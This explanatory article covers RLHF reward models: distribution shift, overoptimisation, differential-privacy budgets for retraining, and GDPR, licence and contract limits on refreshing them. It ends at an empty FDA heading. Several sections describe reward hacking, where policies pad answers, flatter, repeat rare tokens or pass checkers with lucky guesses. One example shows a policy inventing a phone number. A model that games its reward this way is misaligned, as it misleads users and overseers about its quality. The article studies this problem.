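# What happens when a reward model cannot be updated while a policy is being trained

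## What is a reward model, and why do developers refresh it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. People cannot rate every response that a training run produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. The reward model gives each response a single number, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

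A reward model approximates human judgement, and its accuracy depends on the responses in its training data. As the policy trains, its responses change and may no longer resemble that data. Many developers therefore retrain the reward model during training, but a privacy limit, a data licence or an audit requirement can prevent this.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers train it further on roughly 10,000 example questions with good answers until it answers questions. The resulting model is the starting policy. Developers keep an unchanged copy, called the *reference policy*, to measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

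Developers next collect preference data. Meta's procedure, described in *Llama 2* (2023), is typical. An annotator writes a prompt, reads a response from each of two variants of the model, and picks the better one. The annotator also marks how much better it is, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The core of each record is the prompt, the two responses and a label for the preferred one.

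To fit the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score. They then need a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

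$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator chooses the first response. The training loss for a record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights until the average loss over the records is small.

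Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. The data also provide no direct evidence about kinds of response that never appeared in a comparison, so the scores for those responses are extrapolations.

Policy training is the last stage. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats over many prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, against 33,000 for its reward model). Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form for a single response:

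$$\text{penalised reward} = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is a number the developer sets. The average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, measured in nats, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty.

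Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and there are two responses to the same prompt. The first scores 2.0, but its log-probability is −40 under the current policy and −52 under the reference policy. The difference is 12, so the penalty is 1.2 and the penalised reward is 0.8. The second response scores only 1.5, but its log-probability has risen by only 2, so the penalty is 0.2 and the penalised reward is 1.3, higher than the first. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

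The KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, but it doesn't change the reward model. *Controllable AI* (2026) likewise notes that the penalty limits drift but doesn't fix a stale or exploitable reward.

### How the score and the quality come apart

Distribution shift is the growing difference between the responses that the reward model trained on and those that it now has to score. The cause is the training itself, since a policy that has changed at all produces a different mix of responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists what may turn up in the new mix: styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the preference data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for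 Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple example. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses that annotators compared. The reward model then learns that length is good. The policy's answers grow longer, past anything in the data, and at some point more length stops helping while the score keeps rising. (The shift also has a formal account, in terms of the reward model's error under each distribution.)

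Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means better responses. Early in a run, the score and the quality tend to rise together. Later, the quality levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward never quite matched what its developers wanted.

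Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. A policy can do this without intending to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective $r^\star$, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy $\tilde r$, which is used in training. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability towards responses with a high $\tilde r$ and a lower $r^\star$. Padding and flattery are common forms. Lambert mentions a stranger one, the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score because of some quirk in how the reward model was fitted.

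It helps to use "overoptimisation" for the course of a whole training run and "reward hacking" for particular behaviour, although Wang and colleagues list them as near-synonyms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that "reward hacking" also covers exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and that these should not be combined into one rate. Freezing a reward model mainly affects the exploitation of a learned reward.

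Reward hacking can also happen without much distribution shift. If annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones from the start, the error is in the labels, and retraining on more labels of the same kind will reproduce it.

### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's responses at many points in a run, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers and defined its score as the true quality. This model, which they called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work.

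The gold model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, just as a developer would against a reward model built from human labels. The policy trained only on the proxy's score, but the researchers could still compute the gold score of any response, so they could plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy and see where the two curves separated.

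*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this method, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The method also suits studies of retraining, because a gold model can easily label a new batch of responses in the middle of a run.

A weakness of this setup is that the gold model is also a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure departure from the gold score and miss any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, a policy can exploit it without opening a gap between their scores, so a good result in this setting may make the proxy look better than it is.

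### Learned scores and programs that check answers

Developers don't need a learned reward for some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response and, in the simplest case, returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. In another, the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program tests the function against known inputs and outputs. No such program exists for a prompt like "explain opportunity cost", where a good response has to be clear and complete as well as accurate.

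A checking program applies the same rule throughout a run. Unlike a learned reward model, it has no training distribution for the policy to leave, so it does not become less reliable in that way. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, partly because rewards from checking programs are less prone to overoptimisation.

Rule-based rewards are still proxies. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker of final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning behind it. But a programmer can often fix a flaw in a checker by rewriting the rule, without collecting any preference labels. Repairing a learned reward model generally requires new data or new weights, which a constraint may rule out. Developers can also add the two kinds of reward together, in which case only the learned part has this problem.

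### What changes in a refresh

Refreshing a reward model means retraining it during policy training, usually on labelled responses from the current policy. A frozen reward model, also called static or fixed, keeps the same weights throughout.

*Llama 2* reports that Meta refreshed its reward model because the model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses from a changed policy. Annotators delivered preference labels in weekly batches, and Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. The process ran through five successive versions.

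*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle for Meta's social chat products. The team deployed a model, gathered and labelled conversations with it, retrained the reward models, then trained and deployed the next chat model, for 15 versions in all. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the same loop, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that reward-model training is a recurring part of RLHF in such workflows.

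"Refresh" sounds like one operation, but it can change four things, and a developer can change some of them without the others.

The *labels* are new judgements about recent responses. They normally come from people, but they can also come from the reward model's own scores. At each training step, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) labels the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in a group as preferred and rejected, then trains the reward model on those labels, with no new human ones.

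A reward model is frozen as long as its *weights*, the numbers inside it, stay the same. New labels change the weights only when someone retrains the model on them.

The *data kept from earlier rounds* matter because developers rarely refresh a reward model with new data alone. For Llama 2, Meta kept open-source comparisons in the mixture alongside its own growing collection. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) varies this choice, using first-round data, new comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one, or a blend. Developers can also keep old records but give them less weight as they age.

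Finally, the *rules and instructions around the score* alter the reward that the policy receives without changing the reward model's weights. Lambert describes small bonuses for following a required format, penalties for excessive length, and rewards for staying in one language. If the reward model is a language model prompted to judge, the wording of its prompt also belongs here.

A constraint may lock any one of these and leave the rest free, and the remedies that survive depend on which one it is.

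| If this alone is locked | A developer can still |
|---|---|
| New human labels | Refit the weights on old records or on labels from a model; change the rules around the score |
| Weights | Collect new labels to find out where the score is wrong; change the rules, the KL penalty or the stopping point |
| Records from earlier rounds | Retrain on new labels only |
| Rules and instructions | Collect labels, retrain, and change the mix of old and new data |

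More than one lock can apply at once. A developer who has lost access to the old records and may not commission new human labels can still retrain the reward model, but only on model-generated labels, which may repeat the errors that made a refresh necessary. If the weights are also locked, any correction has to come from outside the reward model.

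## Does a privacy budget forbid retraining the reward model?

Preference records can be sensitive because each one contains what somebody asked as well as which answer was preferred. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The record has no name, but few people fit the description. Language models can memorise training data, and attackers can sometimes extract it. A developer may therefore train the reward model under differential privacy and set a limit, called the privacy budget, on how much the training may reveal.

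A developer can usually retrain the reward model even if the first training uses up the whole privacy budget. The spent budget blocks further use of the old records, but the developer can still collect comparisons from new people and train on those. The difficult cases are those where people contribute more than once or private prompts go into policy training.

### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and a randomised computation $M$, such as training a reward model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

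$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, both datasets lead to nearly the same distribution of trained models, so little can be learned from the model about whether a given record was in the data. $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often $10^{-5}$ or one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a certain record was in the data. If we ignore $\delta$, seeing the trained model can make the attacker at most 62% sure at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 88% sure at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 99.97% sure at $\varepsilon = 8$. These are worst cases, but they show that $\varepsilon = 8$ is a weak formal guarantee.

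Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, clips (shrinks) any gradient longer than a set limit, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit. Clipping bounds what one record can contribute and the noise hides that contribution, but the resulting model is less accurate.

### Three rules that decide what a refresh costs

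Under the *post-processing* rule, anything a developer does with a private result keeps the original privacy guarantee, as long as the developer doesn't go back to the records. A policy can therefore query a privately trained reward model any number of times without further privacy loss for the people in the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model on the same data uses more of the privacy budget, which makes a frozen reward model attractive from a privacy accounting standpoint.

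The rule applies only if the reward model itself was trained privately. If a developer trains it normally and adds noise only when training the policy, the usual privacy analysis fails, as Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The analysis of DP-SGD assumes that an update depends only on a small random batch, but every policy update would depend, through the reward model, on the entire preference dataset. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some other analysis would work.

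*Composition* is the rule for repeated use of the same records. In its basic form, the epsilons add up and so do the deltas. This holds whether the second training run starts afresh or continues from the first set of weights. Reweighting old records to suit a changed policy also uses more of the budget, because it is a new use of those records.

*Parallel composition* applies when a developer runs separate computations on groups of records that don't overlap. The total privacy loss is then the largest of the individual losses instead of their sum. Suppose 10,000 people supply comparisons in January, and the developer trains a reward model on them at $\varepsilon = 8$. In April another 10,000 people compare responses from the current policy, and the developer trains on their records alone, again at $\varepsilon = 8$. The guarantee for everybody is still $\varepsilon = 8$. The April training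 can start from the January weights, since those are already differentially private. But putting the January records back into the training mixture, as Meta did with older comparisons for Llama 2, would add to the January group's privacy loss.

### A budget of 8 spread over four trainings

Now suppose there are no new people, and the developer wants to train the reward model four times on the same records with a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Basic composition allows $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for each training run.

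That is safe but wasteful, because it adds up four worst cases that are very unlikely to coincide. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, developed a tighter form of accounting, zero-concentrated differential privacy. It measures the loss of each training by a number $\rho$. The values of $\rho$ add up across trainings, and the developer converts the total to $\varepsilon$ only at the end. A standard conversion is

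$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the total $\rho$ is about 1.05. Each of the four trainings gets a quarter of that, 0.26, which on its own corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7. These four $\varepsilon$ values can sum to more than 8 without exceeding the budget because $\rho$ is the quantity that adds up here.

For Gaussian noise, $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, so a training with a quarter of the $\rho$ needs twice the noise. Holding each training to the basic rule's $\varepsilon = 2$ would take about 3.8 times the noise by the same formula. Each of $k$ trainings on the same records needs $\sqrt{k}$ times the noise of a single training. Five rounds, as in Llama 2's schedule, would need 2.2 times as much, and 15 rounds, as in the cycle for Meta's social chat products, would need 3.9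 times as much. Accounting software for DP-SGD also counts the privacy gained from choosing batches at random, so the exact figures differ in practice.

Could the developer instead divide the old records into four groups and give each group its own full budget? Parallel composition permits it, but it is probably a bad bargain. For a reward model that is a linear function of $d$ fixed features, Cho and Sun prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most roughly

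$$\eta \left( \frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2 \varepsilon^2} \right),$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL penalty weight $\beta$. The first term is ordinary statistical error and the second is the cost of privacy. With a quarter of the records, the first term grows fourfold and the second sixteenfold. Reusing all the records with doubled noise leaves the first term alone and raises the second about fourfold. So with a fixed pool, reuse looks better than division. Parallel composition pays off when the people are actually new.

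### Retiring old data as new data arrive

Whether the old budget covers new records also depends on how a company tracks privacy loss. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) considers companies that receive data continuously. If such a company counts the privacy loss from every training run against its data stream as a whole, the total eventually reaches the limit and all training has to stop, even on new data. Under a policy like this, a privacy budget would eventually prevent the company from retraining the reward model.

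The Sage platform splits the data stream into blocks, for instance one per day, and tracks each block's privacy loss. A training run can use any blocks that still have budget, and Sage adds the run's loss only to the blocks it uses. Once a block reaches the ceiling, Sage retires it permanently. New blocks start with a loss of zero. The whole stream's loss is the largest loss of any block.

With preference data, a developer could collect a block of comparisons every week, cap each block at $\varepsilon = 8$, and retrain the reward model weekly on the four latest blocks at $\varepsilon = 2$ per training. Each block reaches its cap after four trainings, and the developer then retires it. This schedule can continue for as long as new comparisons come in. The oldest comparisons are retired first, and their responses are the least like the current policy's.

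The new data in a refresh depend on the old, because people compare responses from a policy shaped by an earlier reward model, which was trained on the old records. Lécuyer and colleagues' proof covers this case, since it allows the contents of a new block to depend on every model released before it. They designed Sage for ordinary prediction models (their worked example predicts the length of taxi rides), but the accounting doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

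Checking a model against private records also uses budget. Sage adds noise to the test result and accepts a model only if it meets its target after allowing for that noise. If the result is inconclusive, Sage doubles either the budget or the amount of data and trains again, so that the failed attempts together use no more resources than the successful one. Each time a developer tests a reward model on the same private comparisons to see whether it has gone stale, the test therefore uses more of the budget.

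### People who return, and private prompts

Daily or weekly blocks protect single records, which is known as event-level privacy, but they don't protect a person who contributes every week. That person has records in every block, so their total privacy loss keeps growing even though no block exceeds its ceiling. Sage can instead define blocks by person, so that each person's whole history counts against one privacy budget. Lécuyer and colleagues focus on event-level privacy because they consider it practical for large companies, while protection for whole users is more meaningful but much harder to sustain on a stream.

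If the same 200 annotators label every batch and the guarantee covers people, new batches don't add to the privacy budget. The developer has to divide one budget among all the rounds, as in the four-training example, or recruit new annotators. Wu, Inan and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate data for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and policy training, and assuming that each person appears in only one of the three datasets. They note that if people may appear in several, the developer needs to use composition and decide how much of the budget each stage gets.

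The post-processing rule protects people whose records trained the reward model, but not people whose prompts are used in policy training. Each policy update depends on those prompts, so the finished policy can leak them. Wu, Inan and colleagues therefore made a private version of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage. It uses DP-SGD for the updates and makes one pass over each batch, rather than the four in a common implementation, because repeated passes complicate the privacy accounting. Policy training needs no privacy budget if the prompts are public or the developer wrote them.

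### Labels, records or people

How much of the privacy budget a refresh uses depends heavily on what counts as the private item. The weakest common choice protects only the label. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) defends this choice by arguing that prompts often come from public collections, so the annotator's preference is the only secret. It distinguishes a central version, in which the developer holds the true labels and adds noise during training, from a local version, in which the developer receives only labels that are already noisy.

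The usual local method is randomised response, in which the annotator's device reports the true label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite label otherwise. This reduces accuracy considerably. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, halving the extra error takes four times as many labels with the local method but only twice as many with the central one. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

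But local noise has a large advantage for retraining. Under local label privacy, the developer never holds the true labels, so anything done with the noisy ones is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The developer can retrain on the same noisy labels every week, reweight them, or test old reward models against them without using more of the budget.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss of accuracy. They trained a reward model on 38,821 comparisons with randomly flipped labels, then used it to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They also show that flipping multiplies the effective number of labels by $\big((e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)\big)^2$. The third column of the table applies this factor to their dataset, and the last column gives their measured result on held-out preference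 data.

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance that a label is true | Equivalent number of clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 100 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 88% | about 22,500 | 0.607 |

The starting policy scored 0.538, so training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ did not improve it, as one would expect from a hundred labels. A policy trained without privacy scored 0.704, but it used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The gap therefore reflects the change of method as well as the privacy noise.

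Wu, Thareja and colleagues also describe an algorithm that updates the reward model throughout policy training. In each round, the current policy and a more exploratory variant each answer a prompt, a person compares the answers, randomised response protects the label, and the algorithm re-estimates the reward from all the noisy labels so far. The bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Privacy multiplies this bound by the inverse of the factor above, about 1.7 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and about 17 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. They didn't run the algorithm because its exploration rule is computationally intractable, but it shows that privacy and continual retraining are compatible in principle.

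Label privacy would do little for the Parkinson's patient, whose private information is in the prompt. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record: the prompt, both responses and the label. Randomised response isn't enough for this, so developers use DP-SGD, and under composition every reuse of the records adds to the privacy loss.

The strongest of the three choices protects everything a person contributes. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to labels. If someone supplies 50 labels under a total $\varepsilon$ of 8, each label gets only 0.16, and randomised response then reports the true label just 54% of the time. The paper shows that with this method, asking each person for more labels makes the estimate worse.

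Their own algorithm averages the gradient over all of a person's labels, removes people whose averages lie far from the rest, and adds noise scaled to how closely the remaining averages agree. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people and 50 labels each, and had GPT-4 choose between the trained policy's summaries and those of the supervised starting model. At $\varepsilon = 3$ every private method they tried won less than half the time, so the training had made the model worse. At $\varepsilon = 8$ their algorithm's win rate on a model of 2 billion parameters rose from 39% to 63%. With the total number of labels held constant, the algorithm needed more than twice as much noise when each person gave 50 labels as when each gave five. A developer who plans to refresh a reward model under this kind of guarantee would therefore do better to ask many people for a few labels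 each.

### Spending the whole budget on the reward model

The simplest approach is to add noise at every stage of training. Wu, Inan and colleagues did so with GPT-2 models on the Reddit summarisation task, using 179,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They scored the finished policies with a second reward model trained without privacy noise. The largest policy scored 0.40 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 1.14 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 0.93 at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 1.49 without privacy noise. They attributed the uneven pattern to limited tuning. At $\varepsilon = 1$, policies of all three sizes scored below their supervised starting points.

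Privacy lowered scores much less on a task that needed no private reward model. When a public sentiment classifier supplied the reward for writing positive film reviews, the largest policy scored 3.20 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 3.32 without privacy. A noisy reward model could explain part of the difference between the tasks, though summarisation is also harder.

Cho and Sun add noise only to reward learning, and the privacy guarantee extends to the rest of the pipeline by post-processing. Training the reward model once on all the records uses the entire privacy budget. Cho and Sun argue that reward learning is also the best place to add noise. A policy's gradient has no upper limit because a response's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so clipping distorts policy training badly. With a linear reward model on bounded features, the gradient has an upper limit, and a developer can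 set the clipping threshold at that limit.

In their language-model experiment, they kept the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-IT unchanged and trained only a linear output layer on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the private reward model gave the preferred response the higher score 58.9% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. A private version of DPO reached about 52%, and a pipeline with noise in both the reward model and the policy reached about 53%.

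The comparison isn't quite even, because for the other two methods Cho and Sun tested whether the policy assigned more probability to the preferred response, and a policy can write good answers without ranking other people's answers well. They also report no accuracy for the same reward model without noise. Accuracy barely changed with $\varepsilon$, which they attribute to the limits of a linear layer. That would make refreshing the reward model easier, since a tighter budget per training would barely lower accuracy, but a looser budget wouldn't fix a reward model that is right only three times in five.

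Their policy step also leaves much less room for overoptimisation than reinforcement learning does, because the policy never trains against the reward model. The step samples several answers from the unchanged starting model and returns the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The method returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

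*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it adds little because several of its scores are higher at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the data can't influence the result, than at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Is a private reward model easier to exploit?

A private reward model may be easier for a policy to exploit, because privacy noise adds error to the scores and policy training favours responses whose errors happen to be positive. If 16 equally good responses have independent errors, the one with the highest score has an error about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. However, clipping limits the influence of unusual records, so a private reward model may be less likely to learn a quirk from a handful of comparisons.

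The theory partly supports the worry. In Cho and Sun's bound, the privacy term is multiplied by $\eta$, so it doubles when the developer halves the KL penalty. Their synthetic experiments also support the worry when data are scarce. With a weak penalty ($\eta = 2$) and 100 comparisons, their method fell short of the best policy by 0.323, against 0.176 for private DPO, which they attribute to amplified reward errors. With 1,000 comparisons, their method did better than private DPO, falling short by 0.070 against 0.093. Both methods were private, however, so the experiment doesn't separate the error due to privacy noise from the error due to having so few comparisons.

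The closest evidence for language models is a summarisation test by Wu, Inan and colleagues, in which policies trained against a noisy reward model got lower scores from a clean one. But policy training was also noisy, so the final scores don't show whether a policy exploited its reward model or just learned less. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show this either, because the responses in those pairs aren't the ones a policy produces after long training against the score.

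None of these experiments isolates the effect of privacy noise on reward hacking. Researchers could do so with the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, by training two proxies on the same comparisons, one with DP-SGD, and optimising an ordinary policy against each. If the gold score peaks at a smaller KL divergence for the private proxy, the noise has made that proxy easier to exploit.

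## What do data rules, licences and audits actually lock?

Data protection law, licences and product regulation can also hinder updates to a reward model, but few of these rules forbid a developer from changing its weights. Data rules mostly restrict the use of old records. Licences limit who may use or share a model, and some contracts prohibit training on another company's outputs. Audit rules apply mainly to the product that people use, so they tend to delay the release of a retrained policy rather than work on its reward model. In many cases the reward model stays frozen because of a contract, which a developer can renegotiate, or because of the cost of repeating a validation, which a developer can plan for.

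### Purpose limits and storage limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers preference data that could be linked to a person, such as the user who wrote the prompt or the annotator who chose between the responses. A company must state its purpose for collecting personal data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose.

Under the GDPR, whether a company can use people's data to refresh a reward model depends on what it told them when it collected the data. Suppose a clinic told patients that it would use their questions to train and improve its assistant. Retraining the reward model every quarter fits that purpose. If the clinic said only that it would use the questions to evaluate a pilot version, training a reward model for the next version is a new purpose. A clinic that relied on consent then has to ask again. One that relied on another legal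 ground has to weigh how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect patients, and what safeguards it has. It also needs a separate legal ground for using health data, such as explicit consent. The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, but a company that refreshes the reward model of a commercial product can't count on that.

The GDPR also lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the company chooses one and has to be able to justify it. If a developer deletes each comparison after a year, it can keep the reward model's weights but has to use newer comparisons for any later refresh. The developer may keep anonymous records indefinitely, because the GDPR doesn't cover them. But removing names seldom makes free text anonymous, as the Parkinson's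 patient's question showed.

### When erasure forces a retraining

People can ask a company to erase their data, for instance after withdrawing consent, and the company normally has a month to respond. Deleting a comparison from the dataset is easy, but it is harder to say whether the reward model has to change too.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, from the weights or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge that case by case. If a reward model meets this standard, the GDPR doesn't apply to its weights and the developer can leave them unchanged. If it doesn't, the weights may contain personal data, and an erasure request can extend to them. The Board added that when a developer has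 processed data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete the dataset or even the model if a lesser measure would not be enough.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from its users' photos.

A developer under an order like this must either retrain the frozen reward model without the erased records or stop using it. Regular retraining makes compliance easier, because the developer can leave out the erased records at the next scheduled run, provided it comes soon enough. Differential privacy strengthens the case that a reward model is anonymous, but the GDPR sets no value of $\varepsilon$ below which a model counts as anonymous. The policy needs a separate assessment, because it may have been trained on the same person's prompts.

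### Records that have to stay in one place

Health-data agreements often restrict where records may go. In England, researchers analyse National Health Service patient data inside secure data environments, and staff check the results before anything leaves. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, takes the same approach and allows users to download only non-personal data. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029.

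These rules keep the records in one place, but a developer can often still update the reward model by bringing the current policy into the environment that holds them. The policy answers prompts there, clinicians compare the answers, and the reward model trains on their labels without any record leaving.

The difficulty is getting the reward model's new weights out of the secure environment. The staff who check exports must be satisfied that nobody can recover a patient's record from the weights, and a model with billions of parameters is much harder to check than a table of averages. If the weights can't leave, the policy has to train inside the environment too, which may lack the hardware. If the environment's managers agree, the developer can instead send the policy's responses in and receive only scores.

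An agreement can also rule out a particular labeller. MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, comes with a data use agreement that forbids sharing the records with third parties. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, explained in 2023 that this includes sending them to services such as ChatGPT. A team that wanted a language model to label new comparisons would have to run an open model on its own machines or find a hosted service that meets PhysioNet's conditions. The agreement would still allow the team to label the comparisons itself.

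### Licences on reward models and preference data

A non-commercial licence restricts who may use a dataset or model, whether to train a reward model for the first time or to update it. PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from Peking University, has a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Cho and Sun used, have the permissive MIT licence. A company that sells its product can train a reward model on the Anthropic data, but it needs permission to use the Peking data. The non-commercial term usually causes trouble when a research project turns into a product. The company then has to buy a licence or build a replacement, even if it keeps the old reward model unchanged.

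The *no-derivatives* terms in version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences let people make adapted versions as long as they don't share them. A developer could therefore retrain a reward model under these terms and use it internally, but could not publish the new weights. Even that restriction is uncertain, because the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights and whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

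Some licences restrict what a developer may do with a model's outputs. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. On a plain reading, a developer could not use a reward model built on Llama 2 to train a policy from another family, even if the developer kept updating the reward model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but developers who use that model to improve another one and then distribute the result must start the new model's name with "Llama".

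### Hosted judges and terms on their outputs

Some developers use a hosted language model to score responses or label comparisons. Only the provider can change the model's weights, so they are locked for the developer, but the provider can update or retire the model in the middle of a project. The developer can ask for a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and can rewrite the instructions given to the model. For a full refresh, the developer needs its own reward model.

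Training that reward model on the hosted model's labels may breach the provider's terms. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its services to train competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar clause. These clauses most clearly apply to a developer of a general chat assistant, and it is less clear whether they apply to a hospital that trains a narrow tool for its own wards.

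OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 also contained an exception that let customers use outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute those models or sell access to them. A reward model arguably fits that description, since it sorts responses by quality and never leaves the company. The exception would not obviously cover the policy trained against it, because the policy writes text and the company's own customers may well use it.

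These limits come from contracts, so the provider can waive them. If a developer breaches them, the provider can close its account or claim damages. A developer can avoid the problem by using labels from people or from an open model whose licence permits this use. Providers often revise their terms, so a developer with a long training schedule needs to check them before each refresh.

### The FDA and changes planned in advance

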